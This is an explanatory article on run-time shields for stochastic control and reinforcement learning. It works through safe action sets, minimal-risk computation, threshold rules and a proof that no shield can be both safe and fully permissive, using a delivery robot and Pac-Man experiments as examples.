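# Run-time safe action sets and shielding for stochastic control

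## Safe action sets and probabilistic safety specifications

A shield is a run-time component that restricts or replaces a controller's actions, before they reach the system, to enforce a safety specification. The safe action set at a given step is the set of actions the shield allows. A shield does not require access to the controller's internals, so the controller can be a planner, a hand-written program, or a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The shield does require a model of how the system responds to each action, and its guarantees hold only to the extent that the model is accurate.

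The idea of shielding is older than its use in machine learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) places it within supervisory control theory, work from the 1980s on how a high-level supervisor can disable some actions of a lower-level controller. Shields first got that name in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) then adapted them to learning controllers.

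### A delivery robot with two shortcuts

Work on shielding under uncertainty usually models the system as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S with a start state s0, a set of actions A, and, for every state s and action a, a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a) over the next state s′. The Markov assumption is that this distribution depends only on the current state and action.

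*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) compares shields on an MDP small enough to work out by hand. The MDP can be pictured as a robot carrying a parcel past two junctions and then along a final stretch of road. At each junction, the robot can stay on the main path, which always brings it to the next point, or take a shortcut, where it crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise reaches the same point. The final stretch offers no choice and also has a crash probability of 0.1.

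A policy is the rule the controller uses to pick actions. Formally, it maps the history so far (the states visited and the actions taken) to a probability distribution over the available actions, so its choices may depend on the past and may be random. Once the policy is fixed, every event in the run has a definite probability. The robot delivers only if it survives each risky piece of road, so if it takes k shortcuts, it crashes with probability 1 − 0.9^(k+1).

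| Shortcuts taken | Crash probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| First only | 0.19 |
| Second only | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.271 |

### Limiting the probability of a bad state

A probabilistic safety specification marks some states as bad and requires that the probability of ever reaching one from the start state be at most p, the safety limit. A policy that meets this requirement is called safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) give the example of an autonomous taxi whose probability of colliding with another car must not exceed 0.5%.

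If the limit on the robot's crash probability is p = 0.2, a deterministic policy can take a shortcut at either junction but not at both. A policy that always takes the first shortcut and then takes the second with probability q has a crash probability of 0.19 + 0.081q, which stays within the limit for q up to about 0.12. Whether a randomising policy is safe therefore depends on the probabilities it assigns to its actions, so some shields define the safe action set as a set of distributions over actions, as in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026).

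Two quantities recur in almost every shield. The minimal risk Vmin(s) is the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from state s. The action risk Qmin(s,a) is the violation probability if the controller takes action a in s and follows the safest policy from then on. Each determines the other:

Qmin(s,a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vmin(s′), summed over the next states s′

Vmin(s) = 1 if s is bad, and otherwise the smallest Qmin(s,a) over the actions a available in s

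If the MDP contains loops, these equations can have several solutions. The minimal risk is the smallest of them, because a run that loops forever without reaching a bad state counts as safe. Standard algorithms such as value iteration can find it. Value iteration starts from zero outside the bad states and applies the equations repeatedly. Heck and colleagues needed less than a second to compute the minimal risk for the MDPs in their experiments, the largest of which had about 87,000 states.

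For the robot, the minimal risk is 0.1 at both junctions and on the last stretch, since it can keep to the main path from there on. At either junction, the action risk is 0.1 for the main path and 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19 for the shortcut. An action is safest when its action risk equals the minimal risk, so the main path is the safest action at both junctions. A safe policy exists exactly when the minimal risk of the start state is at most p, which is true here.

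The specification so far covers the whole run, however long, and systems that never stop often cannot meet it. Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.1% at every step whatever the controller does. The risk of failure is about 1% over ten steps and about 63% over a thousand. Over an unlimited run failure is certain, so no controller can meet a limit below 1. Jansen and colleagues therefore count only violations within a finite horizon of h steps. They also do this because errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows. Könighofer and colleagues suggest the mission time, the expected battery life or the duration of a safety procedure as natural choices of h.

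A finite horizon can mean h steps from the start of the run or h steps from the current step. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the second meaning, a moving window. In each state, its shield normally allows the actions from which the next h steps can stay safe with high enough probability. Because the count restarts at every step, a system can keep its risk at 1% in each ten-step window and still be almost sure to fail over a few thousand steps. It can also, by bad luck, reach a state where no action meets the limit. The robot's run ends after three steps, so the numbers above still hold for any horizon of three or more steps.

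### From rules about sequences to states to avoid

Many safety rules apply to sequences of states rather than single states. In one of the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The robot's position alone does not show whether it has broken this rule, because it may be on a bomb for a second consecutive step but not a third.

Adding the missing memory to the state solves this. A small automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the run one step at a time, counts the consecutive steps the robot has spent on a bomb. The count starts at 0 and returns to 0 when the robot steps off. On the third consecutive step, the automaton moves permanently to a state "violated". The product of the MDP and the automaton has pairs such as (cell 14, count 2) as its states. Its actions and probabilities come from the original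 MDP, and the automaton updates the count at each step. The robot breaks the rule in the original model exactly when the product reaches a pair marked "violated". With those pairs as the bad states, the definitions of minimal risk and action risk apply unchanged.

Taking the product enlarges the state space. A nine-by-nine grid has 81 cells, and an automaton with four states turns them into as many as 324 pairs. If several rules apply at once, the state counts of their automata multiply. A shield built on the product also has to track the automaton's state at run time, since whether it allows an action can depend on the count as well as the cell.

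The same construction covers a large class of rules, which engineers often write in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". An LTL formula is a safety formula if every run that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can repair. For every safety formula there is a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues define the bad states as all product states in which this automaton accepts. "The drone must reach its target within 30 minutes" is a safety rule, because if the drone has not arrived by then, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "The drone eventually reaches its target" is not a safety rule, because no finite stretch of flight proves that it never will. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can still help with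 such rules by keeping the drone out of states from which it can no longer reach the target, for instance having a flat battery halfway there.

### The classical shield

Alshiekh and colleagues set the tolerated risk p to zero, so any possible bad outcome breaks the specification, however small its probability. Their construction therefore discards the probabilities and uses an abstraction, a finite model that lists only which observations can follow which actions. It treats the environment as the opponent in a two-player game. The controller picks actions, the environment picks among the possible outcomes, and the controller loses if a bad state is ever reached.

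Könighofer and colleagues describe how to solve the game by working backwards from the bad states. The algorithm first marks the bad states as dangerous. It then marks every state in which each available action has some possible outcome that is already dangerous, and repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. The remaining states form the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid the bad states forever, whatever the environment does. The computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph. In a winning state, the safe action set consists of the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the winning region. If the abstraction lists exactly the outcomes that have positive probability in the MDP, the winning region is the set of states with minimal risk zero, and the safe actions are those with action risk zero.

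The backward pass matters because it may be too late to act by the time a problem is visible. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open inlet valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, while 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve whenever the level is above 93 litres. A tank at 94 litres is still within its limits, but once the valve opens it must stay open for three seconds, in which 6 litres can come in while none goes out. The shield also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since 3 litres can drain during the shortest permitted closure. The whole game has 602 states.

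A classical shield guarantees that every shielded policy is safe and that any policy that was already safe stays unchanged. Alshiekh and colleagues call these properties correctness and minimum interference. A shield is permissive if it blocks few actions, and fully permissive if it satisfies minimum interference.

The first guarantee follows by induction. The run starts in the winning region. Every winning state has at least one action whose outcomes are all winning, so the safe action set is never empty there, and any action the controller picks from it leads to another winning state. Bad states are never winning, so the run never reaches one.

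For the second guarantee, suppose the shield blocks an action. Some possible outcome of that action then lies outside the winning region, and from there the environment can force a violation within finitely many steps. If all the outcomes involved have positive probability, a policy that takes the action has a positive probability of violating the specification, whatever it does afterwards. Such a policy is not safe at p = 0, so blocking the action does not rule out any safe policy.

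If the abstraction gives positive probability to outcomes that the real system never produces, the shield blocks harmless actions, so minimum interference holds only relative to the abstraction. Omitting a possible outcome is worse, because the safety guarantee then fails too. Könighofer and colleagues use a camera example to show that a shield can keep a system out of every state that the model labels "collision", but cannot ensure that the vision software recognised the obstacle.

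Within those bounds, the classical shield is convenient. It ensures a property of the entire run by checking only whether the possible next states lie in a stored set, and it needs no record of earlier risks. This convenience is specific to zero risk. Heck and colleagues proved that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield has both guarantees.

### A menu before the choice or a correction after it

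A shield can act before or after the controller chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the controller the safe action set to choose from. A post-shield checks the controller's choice, passes it on if it is in the safe action set, and otherwise replaces it. The replacement is usually one of the safest actions, but it can also come from a backup controller, a simpler verified controller that takes over when the main one cannot be trusted.

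A set of allowed distributions over actions and a post-shield are mathematically nearly interchangeable. Heck and colleagues define a post-shield as a function that takes the history and the controller's proposed distribution over actions and returns the distribution that the system will execute. The allowed set consists of the proposals that the post-shield would return unchanged. Conversely, an allowed set becomes a post-shield once there is a rule for replacing proposals outside it. Their rule keeps only the safest actions and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, or picks uniformly among them if the proposal gave them all zero probability. For example, if a robot proposes to take the shortcut or the safer main path with equal probability and the shield rejects this proposal, the robot takes the main path with certainty.

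Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. A pre-shield is simple to add to these versions, and it leaves the final decision with the learner. A post-shield works with any controller, including one whose policy is already fixed and was designed without a shield in mind. But it complicates learning, because when the shield replaces an action, the reward results from an action the learner did not choose. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the system executed.

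Alshiekh and colleagues tried several shielding arrangements. In a grid world with a moving opponent, their learner found the best route only when it submitted a ranking of three actions, from which the shield took the first safe one, and received no penalty for the unsafe ones. With a single proposal, or with penalties, it settled on a worse route. It never crashed in any of the shielded versions. A post-shield has to stay in place after training, whether or not the designer penalises unsafe proposals, because the finished policy may still contain actions that only the shield prevents.

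### Why zero risk is often too strict

For many systems, no policy has zero risk. A drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically. Sensors and actuators also fail occasionally, and these failures are hard to model without probabilities. Ignoring them is too optimistic, but in a game where the environment may break any sensor at any moment, the controller has no winning move. The delivery robot's last stretch carries a crash probability of 0.1 that no policy can avoid, so neither junction belongs to the winning region and, strictly speaking, the classical shield does not exist.

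Requiring zero risk can block most of a controller's chosen actions, even when zero risk is attainable. Heck and colleagues measured this on four models, each of which has a policy that avoids the bad states with certainty. One was a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. A greedy controller, built to maximise reward without regard to safety, fell into the pit with probability 0.125. It needs no correction under a risk limit of 0.2, but the classical shield, which requires zero risk, let through only 2% of its actions.

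In the two drone-delivery models, the shield allowed 21% and 16% of a greedy controller's actions, and in a battery-management model it allowed 77%. These figures are weaker evidence that the shield is too restrictive, because the greedy controllers were unsafe, with violation probabilities of 0.24, 0.91 and 0.48 respectively. The cautious controller in the first drone model is a fairer test. It crashed with probability 0.014, and the shield still blocked 45% of its actions.

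Such blocking also reduces performance. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages between buildings, in wind that had a 5% chance per cell of pushing it off course. With a tolerated risk of zero over 20 steps, the drone learned to fly the long way round the buildings. With a tolerated risk of 3% or 5%, it learned to fly between them, keeping somewhat farther from the walls than an unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. This is a single grid world, and the size of the advantage will vary with the task, but one would expect an advantage from tolerating some risk when the short route carries a small risk and the long one carries none.

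The natural first repair is to keep the form of the classical shield but require minimal risk instead of no risk, so that the shield allows only the safest actions in each state. Heck and colleagues use this shield as their baseline. It always exists, is safe whenever a safe policy exists, and coincides with the classical shield at p = 0. For the delivery robot, it blocks both shortcuts and brings the crash probability to 0.1. The specification permits p = 0.2, so the robot could have taken one shortcut. However, the shortcut at the second junction is acceptable only if the robot kept to the main path at the first, and the robot's current state does not record which path it took.

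## Scoring each action and blocking the riskiest

A less restrictive shield gives each action a score, its action risk Qmin(s,a), and blocks only the actions whose score is too high. The designer has to compute the scores, often for a very large model, and decide what counts as too high.

### Value iteration and the danger of stopping early

Value iteration starts with the estimate V0, which is 1 in bad states and 0 elsewhere. Each pass leaves the bad states at 1 and updates every other state by the equation for the minimal risk:

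Vk+1(s) = the smallest value of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vk(s′) over the actions a available in s

The value Vk(s) is the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching a bad state from s within k steps, so a specification with a horizon of h steps needs h passes. In the last pass, the sum computed for each action is that action's risk. For the delivery robot, the first pass raises the value of the last stretch from 0 to 0.1, the second carries the 0.1 back to the second junction, and the third carries it back to the first. Further passes change nothing because the robot's route has no loops.

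In a model with loops and an unlimited horizon, the values can keep rising forever, so the program usually stops once a pass changes every value by less than a small tolerance. Most probabilistic model checkers, the programs that compute such probabilities, use 10⁻⁶ by default. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that this tolerance has no formal relation to the remaining error.

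For example, suppose a machine crashes at each step with a probability of one in ten million, finishes its job with the same probability, and otherwise carries on. Crashing and finishing are equally likely, so the true risk of crashing before it finishes is 0.5. The first pass raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0000001, which is a smaller change than the tolerance, so a rule based on absolute change stops there. A rule based on relative change stops after about 900,000 passes, when the estimate is still only 0.083.

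Both answers underestimate the risk, because the values start at zero and only rise, and the iteration stopped too early. A shield that relies on such a result may allow an action far riskier than the limit. In most case studies, value iteration converges fast enough for this not to matter. But Hartmanns and Kaminski note that the problem, first found in hand-made examples, also affects benchmarks and real-life case studies.

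### Bounds from above

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice, once from below and once from above. The second run starts from 1 wherever the risk is not known to be zero, and its values only fall. The true minimal risk always lies between the two, so the program can stop when the gap is small enough. For the robot, the two runs meet after three passes:

| Pass | First junction | Second junction | Last stretch |
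|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Loops can keep an upper value from converging to the true risk. If a robot can park and stay parked, the equation for the parked state is V = V. Every number satisfies it, so an upper value that starts at 1 stays at 1. The remedy is to first search the model's graph for all states from which some policy is certain to avoid the bad states, and fix their risk at 0. These states are the winning region of the classical shield.

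After this preparation, the gap always closes. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof that the gap is at most (1 − η^I)^n after n · I passes. Here η is the smallest transition probability in the model, and I is a number of steps within which every run has some chance of ending under any policy. The bound is very pessimistic. For the robot, η is 0.1 and I is 3, so the bound guarantees a gap of one in a million only after about 41,000 passes.

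Two later methods get an upper bound with less computation. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, run ordinary value iteration for k steps, compute the probability that the outcome is still open after k steps, and derive a lower and an upper bound from the two results. Hartmanns and Kaminski guess the upper bound, then check it. If applying the equations to a set of guessed values raises none of them, the guess is a valid upper bound everywhere. In their worked example, the true probability is 0.5 and ordinary value iteration stops at 0.42. They guess 0.47, but the next pass raises it to 0.476, so the guess fails. They continue value iteration with a smaller tolerance until it reaches 0.474, then guess 0.524. The next pass lowers this to 0.519, which confirms that 0.524 is an upper bound. Their method does not need the graph search, though it needs many guesses on some models.

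Rounding and programming errors can also push a result to the wrong side of the limit. Kohlen and colleagues mention that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration left out a detail that mattered for only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. Their own program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and they used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify it down to low-level code. It was about as fast as unverified programs on 49 benchmark problems with 1 million to 100 million states, and no run reached the ten-minute time limit. The proof does not cover the software that reads and prepares the model.

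A shield that compares the action risk with a fixed limit should use the upper bound on that risk. Some shields compare the action risk with the minimal risk instead, which requires an upper bound on the action risk and a lower bound on the minimal risk.

### Leaving out what does not affect safety

Even fast algorithms fail on a model that is too large to store. Jansen and colleagues built shields for the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. The reward depends on which dots are left, so a full model has to record whether the player has eaten each one, and each dot doubles the number of states. But whether a ghost catches the player depends only on their positions, so the shield's model can leave out the dots. This reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

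This safety abstraction loses no accuracy as long as the details it omits affect neither the movements nor which states count as bad. If the ghosts became more aggressive when few dots remained, for example, the computed risks would be wrong.

A model with 10¹² states is still too large to analyse whole. Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead and analysed each decision separately, which left many smaller models of about a million states each. They also computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if the collisions were independent. This can underestimate the risk, because each calculation assumes that the player takes the best escape from that one ghost, which may lead straight to another. For the largest maze, the computation took 269,426 model-checking runs and about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

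### Tables in advance or lookahead at run time

Such a computation produces a table of action risks. Looking up a risk while the system runs takes almost no time, but the table must cover every situation the controller might meet and must be recomputed if the maze changes.

The alternative is to compute risks only for situations that arise. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) does this in the time between decisions, since many controllers do not decide at every step. For example, a service robot that enters a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the other end. While the robot is in the corridor, the shield builds a small MDP that covers every way the other agents might move before the robot arrives and for a fixed number of steps afterwards. Before the robot arrives, the shield also computes the lowest probability of a violation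 within that horizon for each action available at the next decision.

The other agents' future positions are still uncertain when the shield scores an action, so the score is an average over the possible positions. An action with an acceptable average can still be dangerous in the positions the agents end up taking. If there is time, the shield therefore recomputes the score whenever another agent commits to a move.

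Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 computations for each setting in a two-player version of Snake, where players make decisions at crossings. With a lookahead of up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. The time grows exponentially with the lookahead, and near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds and the slowest computations took minutes. That could suit a factory robot whose tasks last several minutes, but not a fast game. The length of the snakes made little difference to the computation time, although longer snakes greatly increase the number of possible positions and hence the size of a complete table.

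The method has no guaranteed maximum computation time, so the controller may need to choose an action before the scores are ready. It then needs a harmless way to wait, such as stopping, which a robot in a corridor can usually do but an aircraft in flight cannot.

In one Snake experiment, the shield looked 15 steps ahead and allowed only the safest corridors. The shielded learner never lost a training game through a collision. Afterwards it won 96 of 100 games with the shield in place, while a learner trained and tested without a shield won 54. A second experiment, with a more reckless learner, tested the effect of removing the shield after training. The learner trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 unshielded games, while the one trained with a shield won only 698, apparently because a learner that never collides gets little practice in avoiding collisions. Penalising the shield-trained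 learner for every blocked action raised its wins to at most 776. With a shield in place during the test, all the learners won between 906 and 925 games.

### Relative and absolute thresholds

Jansen and colleagues judge an action by comparing it with the safest alternative. Their shield allows action a in state s if

δ · Qmin(s,a) ≤ Vmin(s)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, with δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. The safest action always passes, so the controller always has something to do, even where every action is dangerous. The designer can also change δ during a run without recomputing any risks. Jansen and colleagues lower it when the learner stops making progress and restore it when progress resumes.

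The delivery robot example shows the weakness of this rule. At both junctions, the minimal risk is 0.1 and the shortcut's action risk is 0.19. If δ is 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.095 and the shield allows both shortcuts. A robot that takes both shortcuts crashes with probability 0.271, which is above the limit of 0.2. If δ is 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.114 and the shield blocks both shortcuts, which lowers the crash probability to 0.1. The shield switches from allowing to blocking at the same δ at both junctions, about 0.53, so no value of δ allows one shortcut and blocks the other.

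Randomising the choice of action does not fix the rule. Heck and colleagues apply it to a controller's proposed distribution over actions, using the average risk of those actions. With δ = 0.6, the robot can then take each shortcut with probability up to 0.74. If it does so at both junctions, it crashes with probability 0.228, still above the limit. Raising δ to about 0.66 makes every allowed policy safe, but still prevents the robot from taking one shortcut with certainty.

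Because the rule uses a ratio, it is strict where there is little danger and lax where there is a lot. If the minimal risk is 0, the left-hand side must also be 0, so for every δ above 0 the shield blocks any action with some risk, however small, and is as restrictive as the classical shield. If the minimal risk and δ are both 0.5, the shield allows even an action that leads to certain disaster. Limiting the difference between the two risks avoids both extremes, but it does not help the robot, because the difference is 0.09 at both junctions.

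These failures also occur outside the robot example. Heck and colleagues proved that for any δ and any safety limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the relative rule lets an unsafe policy through, and one in which it blocks a choice even though every policy consistent with the choices made so far would be safe.

An absolute threshold is easier to interpret. The shield allows an action if Qmin(s,a) is at most p. Some states may have no action that meets this condition, so the shield also needs a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues (2022) fall back to the safest action. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) allows all actions whose risk is within a chosen margin of the risk closest to the threshold.

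With p = 0.2, this rule also allows both shortcuts, since each has an action risk of 0.19. This score is the risk if the controller follows the safest policy after the action, and it leaves out the risk the controller has already taken. The score at the first junction is therefore too low if the controller later takes the second shortcut, and the score at the second junction omits the risk from the first shortcut.

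Jansen and colleagues mention a more cautious score, in which the risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the controller behaves as dangerously as possible afterwards. In the robot example, the first shortcut then scores 0.271, while the main path at the first junction and the shortcut at the second both score 0.19. With p = 0.2, the shield blocks the first shortcut and allows the second, so the robot crashes with probability at most 0.19. This is safe and better than allowing neither shortcut, but it doesn't let the robot take the first shortcut instead of the second. To allow either one but not both, the shield must keep a record of past risk.

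The cautious score suits the robot because even the robot's riskiest policy crashes with probability only 0.271. For a drone that can fly into a wall from almost anywhere, nearly every action has a worst-case risk close to 1, so the shield would block nearly all of them. Jansen and colleagues warn that the shield may leave the controller with no action.

### The Pac-Man and warehouse experiments

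In 2020, Jansen and colleagues ran the first experiments with the relative threshold. They used simple learners that choose actions from a few features, such as the distance to the nearest dot in Pac-Man. They trained each learner for 300 games, with and without a shield that looked ten steps ahead. In Pac-Man, a learner wins by collecting all the dots without being caught.

| Maze | Ghosts | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
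|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.40 | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −129 | 340 |

With one ghost, the learner usually won with the shield and nearly always lost without it. With four ghosts, the shielded player lived longer and collected more dots, but it never finished the maze. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player. By the time the danger comes within the horizon, every available action may be bad, and a relative threshold still allows the least bad one.

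They also simulated a forklift that collects packages in a warehouse with other vehicles, and varied how many of the crossings near the crowded exit had a shield. The share of successful runs rose from 0.16 with no shielded crossings to 0.31 with two and 0.71 with eight. Shielding more than eight helped little, which suggests that shielding can be limited to the few places where most of the danger lies.

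Both experiments are evidence that a shield helps a weak learner during training. They show little about whether such a shield can enforce a particular safety limit, because the reported measures are scores and successful runs, which also depend on how well the learner plays.

### What a short lookahead misses

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues varied the lookahead directly in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield uses transition probabilities learned from data and an absolute threshold of 5%, and it falls back to the safest actions and those close to them. They trained 100 learners for each setting and computed the probability that the final policy produces an unsafe run.

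In the "crossroads" environment, the controller chooses once between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. In "gravity", the controller earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well, which may drag it in. Later checkpoints are riskier, and the controller can leave early.

| Lookahead in steps | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward |
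|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In crossroads, every tested lookahead up to 75 steps gave the same result as no shield, because the shield can only help if it detects the danger at the start. With lookaheads of 100 steps or more, it blocked the dangerous road. Könighofer and colleagues (2022) recommend a lookahead longer than the distance between neighbouring decisions, which would have worked here. However, this can require a lot of computation if the shield runs its calculations at run time and the work grows exponentially with the lookahead.

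Gravity has no such cut-off. Each increase in the lookahead made the policy safer but lowered its reward, and at 200 steps it earned almost none. Part of that loss comes from the learned model, which uses worst-case estimates where data are scarce, so a long lookahead reduces reward less when the model is accurate. At 100 steps, the learned shield earned a reward of 8.27 with 4.0% unsafe runs, while the same method with the true probabilities earned 19.86 with 4.5%.

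In the other three environments, the lookahead made little difference to safety. One of them simulates an aircraft avoiding another, and its runs last only 20 steps. The final policy there was unsafe in about 8% of runs at every lookahead, above the 5% threshold. Even when the lookahead covers the whole run, the threshold does not limit the run's risk.

### Reweighting actions instead of blocking them

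A threshold treats an action just below it as fully acceptable and one just above it as forbidden. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, avoid the sharp boundary by making risky actions less likely. If the controller proposes action a with probability π(a | s), and P(safe | s, a) is the probability that the action is safe, the shielded policy is

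π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, b) · π(b | s), summed over the available actions b

This is the controller's distribution, conditioned on the action being safe. The safety probabilities come from a short logic program whose facts and rules have probabilities. In one example, a car's sensors report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and a rule says that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.28. The program needs only the safety rules and the relevant sensor readings, so the designer does not have to supply a complete MDP.

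Yang and colleagues proved that, in every state, the shielded policy is at least as likely as the original to choose a safe action. This is much weaker than a limit on the risk of a whole run. Suppose the delivery robot's controller is equally likely to choose the first shortcut or the main path. Over the next step, the shortcut is safe with probability 0.9 and the main path with probability 1, so reweighting lowers the probability of the shortcut from 50% to about 47%. If the controller always chooses the shortcut, reweighting changes nothing, because an action that the controller never proposes keeps probability zero.

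The method's main advantage is in training. Its formula is differentiable, so a small change in the controller's probabilities produces a small, computable change in the shielded policy. A neural network can therefore learn through the shield, including from actions it did not take. Yang and colleagues also add a training penalty for unsafe policies. They compared the method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no shield, and with a shield that rejects unsafe actions outright. Across three simple games with accurate sensors, their learner committed about 50% fewer violations than PPO and 26% fewer than the learner with the rejecting shield, with similar or slightly higher rewards. In a car-racing game, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, because its sensors detected the grass but did not account for the car's momentum.

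Looking further ahead helped here too, but it took much more computation time. In a version of Pac-Man, looking three steps ahead instead of one lowered the normalised number of violations from 0.82 to 0.57, while the time to evaluate the logic program rose from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. At four steps, it reached 27 seconds.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, replace this computation with learning. They shield whole manoeuvres, called options, such as driving to the next intersection. The safety of an option o satisfies an equation much like the one for minimal risk:

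P(safe | s, o) = average of P(safe | s, a) · [β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o)]

The average is over the option's next action a and the resulting state s′, and β(s′) is the probability that the option ends there. A neural network learns to estimate this quantity from observed transitions, so the method doesn't need a hand-written model of the environment. The shield then reweights the options by their estimated safety.

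In a simulated city with a school and a military zone to avoid, the controller committed almost no violations while learning its task when the shield's estimates came from a separate pretraining phase. When the estimates and the controller were learned together, the controller committed 87% fewer violations than an unshielded learner with the same options. These tests used correct safety rules and noise-free sensors. The estimate covers only the current option, so a manoeuvre can score well and still end at an intersection where every onward route is dangerous.

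## Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Threshold shields fail on the delivery robot's two shortcuts because they don't account for the risk the controller has already taken. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* accepts this simplification to keep the computation manageable. Heck and colleagues give the shield a complete record of the run, which is enough to prevent this failure. But they also prove that even with a complete record, a shield cannot guarantee both safety and full permissiveness, as a classical shield does.

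### The record a shield works from

Their shields are post-shields, functions that take the history and the controller's proposed distribution over actions and return the distribution from which the system draws its action. The history lists the states visited, the actions executed and the distribution each action was drawn from.

The history has to include the distributions because they determine how much risk the controller has taken. A robot that always takes a shortcut has a higher probability of crashing, measured from the start of the run, than one that tosses a coin to decide whether to take it. This is true even when the second robot also ends up on the shortcut.

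The two guarantees, that every shielded policy is safe and that safe policies stay unchanged, concern whole policies. A policy specifies a choice for every history that might occur, but the shield receives only the choices along the path the run has taken.

### A coin flip with two fatal actions

A model with five states shows that safety and full permissiveness can conflict. A fair coin flip leads from the start to either a left state or a right state. Each of these has one action that leads to a crash and one that ends the run safely. The probability of a crash must not exceed p = 0.5.

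| Where the controller picks the fatal action | Crash probability | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | Yes |
| Left only | 0.5 | Yes |
| Right only | 0.5 | Yes |
| Left and right | 1 | No |

Suppose we apply a safe and fully permissive shield to a controller that picks the fatal action on both sides. Since this controller always crashes on its own, the shield must change the controller's choice on at least one side, say the left.

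A second controller picks the fatal action on the left and the harmless one on the right, so it is within the limit. If the coin leads left, its history and proposal are identical to those of the first controller. The same shield is a function of these inputs, so it changes this choice too. This alters a safe policy, so the shield is not fully permissive. If the shield changes the choice on the right instead, the same argument works with the sides exchanged, so no shield in this model can be both safe and fully permissive.

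The argument works for every limit strictly between 0 and 1 if the first-step probabilities are adjusted. For a limit of 0.2, the start can lead to each of the two states with probability 0.2 and otherwise end the run safely. For a limit of 0.9, the start can lead to an immediate crash with probability 0.8 and to each of the two states with probability 0.1. In both cases, taking the fatal action in only one of the two states makes the total crash probability equal to the limit, and taking it in both exceeds the limit.

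Heck and colleagues trace the conflict to a general property of shields. Because a shield decides separately for each history, a shield that allows two policies also allows any policy whose choices along each path agree with one of the two. In the coin-flip model, a shield that allows both policies with one fatal action therefore also allows the policy with two. At p = 0, combining safe policies in this way cannot produce an unsafe one, because a single possible path to a bad state is enough to make a policy unsafe. With a positive limit, risks on several paths can add up to more than the limit even if none exceeds it alone.

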